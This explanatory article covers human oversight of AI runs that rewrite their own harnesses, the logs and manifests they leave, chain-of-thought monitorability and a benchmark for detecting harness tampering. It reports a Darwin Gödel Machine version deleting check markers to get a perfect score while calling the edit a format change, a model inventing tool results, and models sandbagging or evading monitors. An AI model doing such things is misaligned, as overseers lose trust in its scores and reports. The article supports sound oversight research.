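# Human oversight of long AI runs that edit their own tools and prompts

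## What does an AI system do when it optimises its own tools and prompts?

A large language model takes in text and produces text, so to repair a fault in a software project it needs other software to give it the task, run the commands it writes, return the results and end the session. This software is called the harness, and a model together with its harness is called an agent. Engineers have mostly written harnesses by hand, but several research groups have now given that job to a model. The model studies how the agent failed, rewrites part of the harness, tests the new version and continues from there for tens or hundreds of rounds. This repeated cycle is called an optimisation run.

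The model's weights, the numbers that training produced, do not change during the run. The system changes only prompts and code, which a person can read, so overseeing the run looks easier than overseeing training. Whether it is easier in practice depends on how the cycle works and what the system is allowed to edit.

### The parts of a harness

Definitions of a harness vary. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists tools, memory, validators, permission boundaries, execution loops and sandboxes (isolated environments for running code). *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds system prompts and procedures for recovering from failure, and acknowledges that no definition is generally accepted. Most real edits are short, and they give a better idea of the parts than definitions do.

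In one run of the Self-Harness experiments, the prompt that the model reads along with its task initially included an instruction to look around the workspace and find the smallest place to edit. The run replaced that instruction with one to find out which output file the task requires and create a first version of it as early as possible.

A tool is a function that the model can call. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started from a coding agent whose editing tool could only show or overwrite whole files. In a later version, the tool could show a range of lines and replace a single string.

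A memory entry is a note that the system stores for its own later use. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes one from a run on a paper-reviewing task. In it, the system recorded that accuracy had fallen to 52%, from 61% two generations earlier, because the change in between had over-corrected.

The Darwin Gödel Machine added a retry rule to its own control code. If the agent's repair was empty or changed only test files, the code restored the project to its original state and let the model try again, up to three attempts in total.

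The check in that retry rule is part of the harness, so the system can edit it like any other part. The evaluator is separate from the harness and consists of the code, tests or model that scores the agent's finished output. A run that could rewrite the evaluator could give itself any score. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, therefore want grading scripts and logs kept in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox.

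### One iteration

One round of the cycle is an iteration, and all the edits applied during an iteration form one change. The proposer is the model that writes the edits, and the executor is the model that attempts the tasks with the edited harness. They may be the same model.

An iteration begins with a proposal. The proposer works from traces, the step-by-step records of an agent's messages, tool calls and results, mostly from failed tasks. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a separate model reads such a trace, picks one improvement and describes it like a ticket for a software engineer. The agent then makes the change to its own code. Next, the executor runs a set of tasks with the new version, and the evaluator scores each result. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of faults that users reported in open-source Python projects, a task's score depends on whether a set of tests passes after the agent's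 repair. A selection rule then determines whether the new version survives and which version the next iteration will edit. Finally, the system stores the version with its score.

Write H for a harness and rᵢ(H) for its result on task i, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The average score of H on n tasks is

S(H) = [r₁(H) + r₂(H) + … + rₙ(H)] / n

In the basic procedure, the run returns the stored version with the highest S(H). With 60 tasks, solving one more raises S(H) by 1.7 percentage points. S(H) is also noisy, because the same model with the same harness may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

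The n tasks are the search set, and their scores steer the run. The user wants a high pass rate on tasks of that kind in general. Shah and Kathrotia write this aim as expected success over the whole distribution of tasks, within a limit on computing cost. Nobody can compute that expectation directly, so investigators estimate it with a held-out set of tasks, which they keep from the run and use only to check whether a gain carries over.

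A system's score can rise more on the tasks used during its search than on the full benchmark. Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine on 50 tasks from Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, and the score on those tasks rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full benchmark, most of which the run had not used, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. That gain of 16.5 points is still large, but it is smaller than the 24-point gain on the search tasks.

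Every new version has a parent, the version that the proposer edited to make it, and its lineage is the chain of parents back to the starting harness. An unreviewed iteration is one whose change no person has examined before the next one builds on it. Iterations are unreviewed by default in the three systems compared below. None of the published algorithms contains an approval point, where the run must stop until a person accepts a change. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers did monitor its code changes, but the algorithm does not require their approval to continue.

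### Three designs

The three systems differ chiefly in how much of themselves they can rewrite.

| | Self-Harness | Darwin Gödel Machine | HyperAgents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run may edit | Declared settings in one harness file | The coding agent's own code | The agent's code, including the code that writes the edits |
| Stays fixed | Model, evaluator, tasks | Model, benchmark, archive rules, choice of parents | Model, evaluator, tasks, number of iterations, choice of parents (in the main experiments) |
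| Next iteration starts from | The latest accepted harness | Any stored version, by weighted chance | Any stored version, by weighted chance |
| Run returns | The last accepted harness | The version with the highest score | The version with the highest score |

Self-Harness is the most confined. In each iteration the system groups failed tasks by cause, and the model drafts several small edits, each aimed at one pattern of failure. With each edit comes a change manifest, a record that states the edit's evidence, purpose and predicted effects. The system then tests every candidate on two groups of tasks. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in the number of passed tasks on the two groups, an edit survives only when

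Δ₁ ≥ 0, Δ₂ ≥ 0, and at least one of them is greater than 0.

The rule is meant to prevent regressions, which are tasks that worked before an edit and fail after it. But it checks totals, so an edit that fixes two tasks and breaks a third in the same group still passes.

Hangfan Zhang and colleagues call the second group of tasks "held-out" because the proposer has no access to its traces. However, the system uses scores on these tasks to decide which edits to keep, so a reviewer should count the group as part of the search set. A smaller problem is that when several edits pass, the published algorithm merges them and starts the next iteration from the combination without applying the acceptance rule to it. Two edits that are harmless separately could conflict when merged. The reported results show no sign of damage from this. In all nine pairings of three models with three benchmarks, the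 final harness beat the initial one on both groups of tasks, with overall gains between 3.5 and 40.6 percentage points.

The Darwin Gödel Machine has a far larger space to search, since the agent can rewrite any of its own code, and many rewrites break it. In the SWE-bench run of 80 iterations, each of which produced one new version, only 51.3% of the versions (41 of 80) could still edit code. The system discarded the rest. It kept every working version in an archive, poor ones included, and drew parents from the archive at random with the weight

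w(H) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10·(S(H) − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + c)

where c is the number of working children that H already has. The first factor favours high scores and the second favours versions that the run has neglected. Take a version with a score of 0.5 and four children: its weight is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10. A version with a score of only 0.3 and no children has a weight of about 0.12, so the weaker version is the likelier parent. This is not just a theoretical possibility. The lineage of the best agent in the SWE-bench run includes two versions that scored below their own parents, at iterations 4 and 56. Someone who reviewed only the record-setting versions would miss some of the ancestors of the harness that the run returned.

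Zhang and colleagues report that their agent's score on a subset of SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The score reached only 23.0% when the run kept just its latest working version instead of an archive, and 39.0% when the unmodified starting agent wrote all the edits. A single run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The 50.0% was measured on the same tasks that guided the search. There is some evidence that the gain is more than an adaptation to those tasks, because the same agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used in that run, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent.

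The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot edit the procedure that reads its results and decides what to improve, which people wrote with coding in mind. HyperAgents makes that procedure editable. Its program combines a task agent, which does the tasks, with a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. The meta agent starts with a one-line instruction to modify any part of the codebase. In 100-iteration runs on two tasks, predicting which research papers a conference accepted and designing reward functions for a simulated walking robot, the system added a performance tracker and a persistent memory to its own improvement procedure.

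To test whether the improver itself had got better, Zhang and colleagues moved the evolved programs to a third job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, where they initially scored 0.0. The researchers then froze the meta agents, which write the edits, and let them rewrite the task agents for 50 iterations. The best versions reached a median accuracy of 0.630 over five runs, while the original meta agent ended at 0.0 after the same number of iterations. Moving only the evolved meta agent gave 0.620, so it accounted for nearly all the benefit. The comparison probably overstates the evolved programs' advantage somewhat, because the original task agent scored zero for failing to give its answers in the required format, and one working fix to the format would have raised its score.

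For a reviewer, the initial zero matters more than the final 0.630. S(H) measures how well the task agent does its job now, so a change to the meta agent can leave S(H) unchanged and show its effect only in the edits that later versions receive. Lineage is also a weaker guide here, because the meta agent can read the whole archive. An idea can pass from one branch to another without a parent-child link, and the chain of code changes will not show where it came from. The developers kept the evaluator out of the system's reach, partly to prevent the system from gaming the evaluation. They describe opening that boundary as future work, and have already run preliminary trials in which the system edits the rule for choosing parents.

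### From proof to test

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, could rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite would be an improvement. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice, and current systems test their rewrites instead.

Under the proof rule, a reviewer would mainly have had to ask whether the formal goal was the right one. A test shows only that one version did well on n tasks according to one evaluator, so the reviewer first has to check that the evaluator still measures what it measured at the start. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account of the project for general readers, describes a side experiment in which the developers asked the system to stop inventing the results of tools it had never run. One version reached a perfect score by disabling the detection of the fault instead of fixing it, which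 the developers discovered by reading the lineage. This is harness tampering, an edit that breaks the integrity of how versions are run, scored, recorded, selected or passed on, whatever the intent behind it.

Even with an intact evaluator, an edit's gain may not hold outside the search set, and its effects in situations that no task covers remain unknown. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper warns that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, the loop could amplify misaligned behaviour over successive generations. When a run can also edit the component that writes its edits, as in HyperAgents, a reviewer must consider what edits a version will write, even if its behaviour on tasks looks fine.

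## What records does the run leave, and how far can a reviewer trust them?

A reviewer usually examines an optimisation run afterwards, through its records: the stored versions, scores, traces and the proposer's stated reasons for its edits. Fixed code writes some of these records as things happen, but a model writes the others, and it can misdescribe what it did or misjudge what an edit will do.

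*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, AHE, designed around both kinds of record, and reports how often the proposer's predictions came true. In the main run, GPT-5.4 both wrote the edits and attempted the 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work. The run took ten iterations and about 32 hours, with no person in the loop, and the pass rate rose from 69.7% to 77.0%.

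### Files, commits and traces

AHE divides the harness into seven types of component and keeps each type in its own files: the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the tool code, the middleware (code that runs between the model's steps and can intercept what passes), the skills (instructions the agent loads when needed), the settings for sub-agents, and the long-term memory. A reviewer can therefore tell from the file names whether an edit changed code that runs or advice that the model may ignore.

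Each logical edit becomes one commit in Git, a version-control program that stores the exact lines before and after, so a reviewer can see what changed without relying on the proposer's explanation. Lin and colleagues started from a nearly empty harness, with one tool and no middleware, skills or memory, so that they could attribute later gains to the loop. This also meant that almost everything in the final harness has a commit that introduced it. The system did take in some outside material during the first iteration, when a separate agent wrote a few skills from the framework's source code and public references on coding agents.

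Traces are harder to use, since one iteration produces millions of tokens of them. AHE gives them to a second agent, which writes a report on why each task failed or succeeded, and then an overview of all the reports. The system also keeps the raw traces, but the proposer is instructed to read the reports first and to open a raw trace only when a report is missing or insufficient, which "should be rare".

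The evidence behind most edits is a model's diagnosis, and in this run the same model made the diagnosis, wrote the edit and attempted the tasks. If the diagnosis is wrong, the edit and its stated reason will repeat the error, and someone has to check the original trace to find it. The instructions make one exception, which is that after an edit to middleware the proposer must read at least one raw runtime log, because automatic validation cannot catch the crashes and start-up errors that appear there.

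### The change manifest

The proposer files an entry in a change manifest for every edit. The table condenses the published entry for one of the edits the system tested in iteration 5.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Edit | chg-8, commit 4e0aab9 |
| Component | Tool code (the shell tool) |
| What changed | Once a final check has succeeded, the tool marks the output files as protected and blocks later commands that would delete them |
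| Failure pattern | The agent produced a correct result and then deleted it while tidying up, despite a prompt rule against this |
| Why this component | The tool can stop the command at the moment of execution |
| Predicted fixes | Four tasks: path-tracing, configure-git-webserver, polyglot-rust-c, large-scale-text-editing |

The template also has a field for tasks that the edit might break. The published entries leave it out.

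A reviewer can check an entry like this against the task results. In path-tracing, the agent has to render an image. Before the edit, it failed both attempts because it deleted the finished image. After the edit, it passed both. Two of the other predicted tasks also recovered, and configure-git-webserver partly recovered.

The system does this check itself at the start of the next iteration. It compares each edit's predicted fixes and regressions with the tasks whose results changed, and reverts the files if it judges the edit bad. This verdict is less reliable than it sounds, because the system evaluates all the edits in an iteration together. A second edit in the same iteration added prompt rules against the same tidying-up, and its entry listed the same four predicted fixes, so the scores cannot show which edit was responsible. At least for path-tracing, the traces do show this, because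 the agent again tried to delete the image and the shell tool stopped it.

Reverting an edit also gets harder with time. The proposer extended this guard in iterations 6 and 8, so a reviewer who wanted to remove the original edit after the run would have to deal with the two edits that build on it.

A reviewer could match edits to the wrong test results, because each iteration's folder holds its new edits alongside the results for the previous iteration's edits. The scores for a manifest are in the next iteration's folder. Only the commit identifies an edit, because edit numbers repeat. Three different edits among the published entries are labeled chg-1.

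### Who can write to the log

The proposer may write only in the folder that holds the harness. It has read-only access to the run directory, the tracer (the code that records traces), the verifier (AHE's evaluator) and the model's settings. Lin and colleagues say this restriction blocks shortcuts, such as disabling the verifier, swapping in another model or raising the reasoning budget, and ensures that every gain can be attributed to an edit of the harness.

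Two episodes in the development of the Darwin Gödel Machine show what can go wrong without such a boundary. In the first, the agent invented a log. When its context had grown very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model in that system, sometimes stopped calling tools and typed out a tool call and its result as ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues print an example in which six database tests appear to pass in 0.001 seconds, though no test had run. The model then explained what each test had verified and attributed the speed to the tests' use of a stand-in for the database program. The text stayed in the agent's context and, according to Sakana AI, the agent later took it as proof that its code changes had passed.

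A reviewer who skims a trace could make the same mistake, since the invented result looks like a real one. To prevent this, the code that executes the tools can log each call separately from the trace, so that a missing entry shows the call never happened.

In the second episode, the side experiment on invented tool results, the developers used roughly this kind of check, and the system disabled it. The control code put special markers in the log at every real tool call, and the scoring function searched the model's own text for those markers, since any found there had to be imitations. Over the 150 iterations, one version reached the maximum score of 2.0 after only two edits in its lineage, while the best version that left the check intact scored 1.67.

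The winning edit had removed the markers that the scoring function looked for, so the function had nothing to find. The developers had told the system not to change the markers and had hidden the scoring function from it. They found that the system cheated this way more often when it could see the function, so hiding the function helped but did not always prevent the cheating.

In the edited code, the system's comments describe the change as a switch to a structured log format. Programmers often make such changes, so a reviewer who read only the comments would probably have let it through. The deletion was visible in the lineage, where the stored difference between parent and child shows the marker lines being removed, but the reader had to know what the markers were for. Sakana AI says the problem was easy to detect in this case, and a perfect score after two edits is conspicuous. The same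 deletion in the middle of a long lineage, with a modest gain in score, would attract less attention.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's markers came from code that the agent was free to edit. AHE rightly puts its tracer and verifier outside the editable folder, but its published form states the limits as rules in the proposer's prompt. This is a weakness, because the Darwin Gödel Machine also relied on an instruction and the system broke it. AHE's proposer must save its manifest outside the harness folder, so it can evidently write to at least one place there. A reviewer should ask whether file permissions enforce the limits, and should compare the verifier's files after the run with a copy from before.

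Making the tracer read-only can't prevent misleading traces, because the tracer stores whatever a tool returns and the tool's code is in the editable folder. By the end of the AHE run, the shell tool had grown to 1,364 lines and was adding its own hints to command output. If a future edit made a tool report success too readily, the tracer would record the misleading message unchanged.

### Do the stated predictions come true?

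Lin and colleagues compared the manifests with the outcomes over nine rounds. They measured precision, the share of predicted changes that happened, and recall, the share of actual changes that the proposer had predicted. The random figures come from choosing tasks at random.

| | Precision | Random | Recall | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes | 33.7% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 10.6% |
| Regressions | 11.8% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

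The proposer predicts fixes about five times better than chance, so its stated reasons evidently have some connection with what the edits do. But two of every three predicted fixes don't happen, and individual rounds range from almost no correct predictions to almost all.

Over the whole run, the proposer warned that 43 tasks were at risk of breaking, and five of them did break. Another 40 tasks broke without warning. The paper describes the proposer's hit rate as about twice the random rate, but five hits are very few. Random guessing would yield about 2.4 hits in 43 tries, and by a rough calculation it would yield five or more about one time in ten. The data are therefore only weak evidence that the proposer can foresee regressions.

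Someone who reviewed the run by reading its manifests would not have been warned about 40 of the 45 regressions. AHE's automatic verdict doesn't link those regressions to particular edits either, because it matches each edit's predicted regressions with the actual ones, and no entry predicted these. The prompt tells the proposer to look for regressions in the results and to diagnose them if they outnumber the fixes, but the explanation still comes from the proposer.

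A reviewer can find regressions on the search set without predictions by comparing each task's results before and after an iteration, and fixed code can do this. Separating real changes from noise is harder. AHE attempts every task twice per iteration. If a task passes half the time regardless of the harness, its number of passes has a 31% chance of rising from one iteration to the next and a 31% chance of falling. Some of the fixes and regressions in the table are probably noise of this kind, which would lower the proposer's apparent accuracy.

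Stated reasons can also leave out some of an edit's effects. The first iteration added 68 lines of general working rules to the system prompt. The proposer did not predict that this would fix a database-recovery task, yet the task went from one pass in two attempts to two in two and stayed there for the rest of the run. According to the paper, the traces show four of the eight new rules being applied in that task. This unpredicted effect was beneficial, but the entry would have looked the same if it had been harmful.

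A good explanation of a change may not show how the agent will use it. The guard against tidying up let the agent explicitly override a block, for cases where deletion was legitimate. Two iterations later, the agent set up a working web server, tested it, used the override to delete the page it had just published, and failed the task. Its stated motive was to leave things clean for grading. The override was in the manifest from the beginning, and a reviewer could have approved it as a sensible exception, since only the later traces showed how the agent used it.

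### Approving edits one at a time

Even if a reviewer approves each edit on good evidence, nobody has yet approved the combination of edits in the final harness. Lin and colleagues examined this by inserting components from the final harness into the starting one, one at a time.

| Harness | All 89 tasks | 30 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 69.7% | 51.7% |
| New memory only | 75.3% | 63.3% |
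| New tools only | 73.0% | 46.7% |
| New middleware only | 71.9% | 50.0% |
| New system prompt only | 67.4% | 46.7% |
| All four | 77.0% | 53.3% |

The memory, tools and middleware gain 5.6, 3.3 and 2.2 points separately, a total of 11.1, but together with the new system prompt they gain only 7.3. Lin and colleagues conclude that the components interfere with one another. Their explanation is that the memory, middleware and prompt all push the agent to recheck its work before finishing, so on long tasks the full harness uses its limited steps on repeated checks.

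Comparing 11.1 with 7.3 exaggerates the shortfall, because 11.1 leaves out the system prompt, which lost 2.3 points on its own. With the prompt included, the separate effects add up to 8.8, only 1.5 points more than 7.3. The percentages are consistent with two attempts per task, or 178 in all, so the gap is about three attempts, which chance could easily produce. On the hard tasks, the memory alone passed 38 of 60 attempts and the full harness passed 32. A user with mostly hard tasks might therefore have done better to accept the memory and refuse the rest, but this difference is also small enough that the comparison needs repeating.

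Even without these numbers, there is reason to review edits in combination, because separately harmless edits can conflict here, just as they can when Self-Harness merges them. A reviewer who checks commits one at a time also has to test the assembled harness, which in a long run changes at every iteration. Most of the final system prompt came from the 68 lines of the first iteration, whose rules sound reasonable and seem to have helped with the database task. But the system-prompt row shows that the finished prompt, inserted alone, did no better than the prompt it replaced, and possibly worse.

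### Prompts that a reviewer can compare

How much a commit tells a reviewer depends on how the proposer made the edit. If the proposer changes two lines of a prompt, Git shows those two lines, but if it rewrites the whole prompt, Git shows the old text removed and the new text added, and the reviewer must work out which of the old instructions remain.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which rewriting an agent's memory destroyed useful information. The agent was tested on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate everyday applications such as e-mail, and a model rewrote the entire accumulated memory at each step. At step 60 the memory held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. One step later the memory held 122 tokens and accuracy had dropped to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had reached with no memory. The paper calls this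 context collapse.

This collapse is a single case from one system, though the paper argues that any method letting a model rewrite the whole text runs the same risk. It was easy to notice because more than 99% of the text vanished and the score fell by almost ten points. A rewrite that dropped one safety instruction out of two hundred would barely change the length, and it might not lower the score either, since the search set may have no task that depends on that instruction.

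The alternative in the same paper stores the prompt or memory as a list of short items. Each item has an identifier and two counters, one for how often the agent marked it as helpful and one for how often it marked it as harmful. The model proposes only new or corrected items, and ordinary code merges them into the list. A reviewer can see when an item entered the list and what happened to it afterwards, and can delete it without changing the others.

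The counters record only the agent's own opinion of which items helped. A separate step removes items that score as similar in meaning to others, so it could delete an instruction that differs from another in one important exception. A tidy record also doesn't guarantee a better harness. Qizheng Zhang and colleagues report an average gain of 10.6% over other methods on agent tasks, but when Lin and colleagues ran the method on Terminal-Bench 2, it scored 68.9%, slightly below the starting harness's 69.7%. A reviewer should still prefer itemised edits because they leave a history that a person can check, whether or not they improve the score.

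### The model's written reasoning

Many current models write a chain of thought, which is working text produced before they act. It could include information that a manifest omits, such as that the model proposing an edit identified a risk and went ahead anyway. A system that removed the markers its score depended on might have written down why.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) sets out five conditions for a model's written reasoning to be useful in oversight. The model must need to write out its reasoning to solve complex problems. The text must be readable, and it must reflect the computation the model actually performed. A monitor must be able to detect harmful behaviour from it, and it must add to what the monitor could learn from the actions alone. Failure of any one condition undermines the use of the text, and recent evidence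 is relevant to most of them.

Models can complete increasingly long tasks without writing down their reasoning. *Think Fast* (2026) tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, with written reasoning switched off. It estimated that the best model could complete half of the tasks that take a person a little over three minutes, and that this task length had doubled about every 373 days. Three minutes is too short for a person to build a new tool, but it might well be enough for a one-line change to a prompt, so a reviewer might find no written reasoning behind such a change.

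A model's written reasoning may not be faithful to how it reached its answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian press report, describes an experiment that the AI company Anthropic published in April 2025. Researchers slipped hints into test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. These are old models, and the measure is open to dispute. The same article cites work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who found that a hint can shape the written steps without being explicitly mentioned. For some models, more than half of the explanations classed as unfaithful counted as faithful under other measures.

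A model that can control its chain of thought could keep incriminating material out of it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little such control and treated this as reassuring. But on 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

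OpenAI notes that its findings on evasion come largely from tests that instruct the model to evade, and that it saw no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. It also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But Astra's monitorability also fell on OpenAI's standard tests, according to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum. The card distinguishes ordinary conditions from those that encourage evasion. An optimisation run is closer to the ordinary conditions because nobody tells the proposer to deceive the reviewer, but it does put the proposer under constant pressure to raise the score.

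Later evidence also suggests that models are becoming harder to monitor. Davies and Bearman note that Google DeepMind found its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, although its reasoning remained legible. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how much models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control that reasoning. Better base models and some architecture changes increased what models could do without it, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase their control over it. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies but expect chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder as models scale. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar view from its own tests of unreleased models. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*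 (2026), published in December, states that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

Reading a model's written reasoning can make a reviewer less accurate. Exame describes an AISI simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the log of actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. Neither the number of records nor the cause is public, and the two models are closely related, so they may miss the same problems. Exame also mentions other experiments in which the reasoning in some cases revealed problems that the actions did not. Still, the result is a reason to have reviewers judge the actions and code before reading the reasoning.

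If the proposer wrote in its reasoning that it would disable a check to raise its score, that is strong evidence, and the reviewer knows which commit to open. The reviewer learns little from finding no such statement. In many runs, the reviewer will not have the raw reasoning to read. Developers have reasons to withhold it, including that competitors could train on the text, and Davies and Bearman found that none of the three leading developers reports on all five of their conditions.

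The trend may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. This training improved monitorability in three test models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately degraded. But it changes a model's weights, so the developer would have to apply it before an optimisation run begins.

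## Can a reviewer find a harmful edit inside a single change?

The smallest task in reviewing an optimisation run is deciding whether the change from one iteration contains a harmful edit. Even this can be hard, because a change may touch many files while the harmful part takes up only a line or two. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) planted harmful edits in real changes from earlier runs and asked eight language models to find them. The two best models found about 85% of the harmful edits, but they also flagged more than 9% of the harmless edits planted for comparison. The researchers did not give people the same test, so the evidence on human reviewers has to come from studies of ordinary code review.

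### Classifying a harmful edit

Wang and colleagues classify harness tampering by the function where the damage occurs and the obligation the edit breaks. There are five functions. Execution loads, configures and runs a version, and an edit could make it run a different version from the one under test. Evaluation turns outputs into scores, and an edit could make it count an unfinished task as a pass. Selection decides which versions survive, and an edit could make it keep one that failed the acceptance rule. Recording stores results and decisions. In the paper's own example, a two-line edit replaces the computed accuracy with 1.0 before the system saves it. Propagation supplies versions, memory and records to later iterations, and an edit could omit failures from the memory it passes on.

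The seven obligations are conditions that must hold. The examples in the table are simple illustrations of how an edit could break each one.

| Obligation | Condition | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it | A score for solved tasks rewards any answer in the right format |
| Representational fidelity | A record or output matches what it represents | The saved accuracy differs from the computed one |
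| Procedural integrity | A computation or decision follows the procedure that governs it | The rules call for an average of three attempts, and the code takes the best |
| Authorisation and access boundaries | An action and the resources it uses stay within permitted limits | The agent reads the held-out tasks |
| Protected artefact and state integrity | A protected object keeps its required identity, contents or validity | An edit alters a test file that should stay fixed |
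| Provenance and source attribution | An item carries the correct producer, version, run and source | An old version's result appears under a new version's name |
| Required-set completeness | Every required member is present when a judgement is made | The average leaves out tasks that crashed |

A full label names one function and one obligation. The false accuracy of 1.0 is labeled "recording" and "representational fidelity" because the stored number no longer matches the actual result. The label depends only on how the change altered the code, not on whether the edit helped the new version.

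Some real cases fit several labels. When the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers from its log, the damage began in recording but showed up in evaluation as a perfect score. One reviewer might call this an incomplete record, and another a change to a protected object, since the developers had told the system to leave the markers alone. The paper's rule is to choose the function whose obligation fails directly. Here that is probably recording, but which of its obligations to choose is less clear.

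### Planting edits in real changes

Wang and colleagues planted new edits in changes recorded from real runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, HyperAgents and AFlow, a system that searches for better workflows of model calls. This let them know which edits were harmful while keeping the surrounding clutter that makes harmful edits hard to find. Recorded changes come without verified labels, and artificial changes written from scratch lack that clutter. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote one to five pairs of edits for each change, using a prompt that included real cases of tampering the researchers had identified by hand.

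Each pair has a harmful edit and a benign control. Both go in the same place and appear to serve the same purpose, but only the harmful edit breaks an obligation. For instance, if the harmful edit saves a false accuracy, the control might save the true one in a tidier format. Because Sol wrote both, an auditor can't succeed just by recognising Sol's style.

An advantage of this method is that no model has to judge afterwards which edits are harmful. But some labels may be wrong, because Sol may have written a "harmful" edit that does no harm or a "benign" one that does. The researchers checked a subset by hand.

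The finished test has two tasks. In classification, with 1,765 samples, the auditor receives a change with one segment marked and decides whether that segment is tampering. In localisation, with 1,801 samples, nothing is marked, and the auditor must list the lines that contain tampering. In both tasks, the auditor must also name the function and obligation, and it sees the complete change and the earlier version of every file the change modifies.

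### How well the models did

In the table, recall is the share of planted harmful edits that the auditor located, and the last column is the share of benign controls it wrongly flagged.

| Auditor | Marked segments judged correctly | Recall when nothing is marked | Benign controls flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 53.7% | 48.2% | 35.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.0% | 58.7% | 7.4% |
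| Grok 4.6 | 83.6% | 59.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.1% | 79.0% | 6.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% |

Claude Opus 5 scored highest at judging marked segments, at 90.4%. Gemini 3.7 Flash and the small Qwen model barely beat random guessing, which scored about 50%. The strongest models scored similarly on this task but differed more when they had to search. Luna and Opus were less than one point apart on marked segments but more than nine points apart in recall.

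A reviewer who already suspects a segment can therefore get a fairly good second opinion from several models. Finding the segment in the first place depends much more on which model is used.

Scanning for suspicious words doesn't reliably identify harmful edits. Wang and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier that relies on the words in a text, and it judged only 56.2% of marked segments correctly. The low accuracy is also some evidence that the pairs are well matched, since the harmful edits evidently don't stand out by vocabulary.

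Training a small model to detect harmful edits also worked poorly. After training on the researchers' samples, Qwen's recall rose from 48.2% to 83.4%, close to Opus's, but it also flagged 81.2% of the benign controls. Wang and colleagues suggest using the trained model for screening where high recall matters most. However, it would hardly reduce the number of edits left to review, because it flags harmful and benign edits at nearly the same rate.

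### What the error rates mean for a person

Suppose a reviewer gives Luna 1,000 edits, of which 50 are harmful. With a recall of 74.9%, Luna finds about 37 of the harmful edits and misses about 13. It also flags 6.3% of the 950 harmless edits, or about 60 false alarms. Fewer than four in ten of the roughly 97 flagged edits are harmful.

Someone still has to read those 97 edits and decide which 37 to reject. That is much less work than reading all 1,000, and harmful edits are far more common among the 97 than in the whole set. The 13 harmful edits that Luna missed are harder to find because they are among the about 900 it passed, and a random sample of 100 passed edits would contain only one or two of them.

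A stronger model misses fewer harmful edits but raises more false alarms. At Sol's rates, the reviewer would miss about seven harmful edits instead of 13, and would have to dismiss about 88 false alarms instead of 60. The localisation test cost about $244 with Sol and $8 with Luna, though even Sol cost only 14 cents per sample. If a harmful edit could do serious damage, six fewer misses seem worth the extra false alarms.

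The share of flags that are real depends heavily on the assumption that 5% of edits are harmful. If only five of the 1,000 edits were harmful, Luna would find about four of them and raise about 63 false alarms, so one flag in 18 would be real. A reviewer who has to dismiss 17 false alarms for every real case may start dismissing flags without reading them properly.

These false-alarm figures may be too high for ordinary edits. Sol wrote the benign controls to resemble tampering in both place and apparent purpose, but most edits in a real change don't resemble it. For example, a new prompt sentence about reading the task carefully should be easier to clear than an edit to the code that saves scores. However, the published rate counts only flags on the planted controls and leaves out flags on other lines of the recorded change, so the test doesn't measure how many flags a reviewer would get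 from a whole change. The rates are also averages over changes, so treating them as rates per edit is an approximation. The same uncertainty applies to the paper's audit of released runs, which used Luna.

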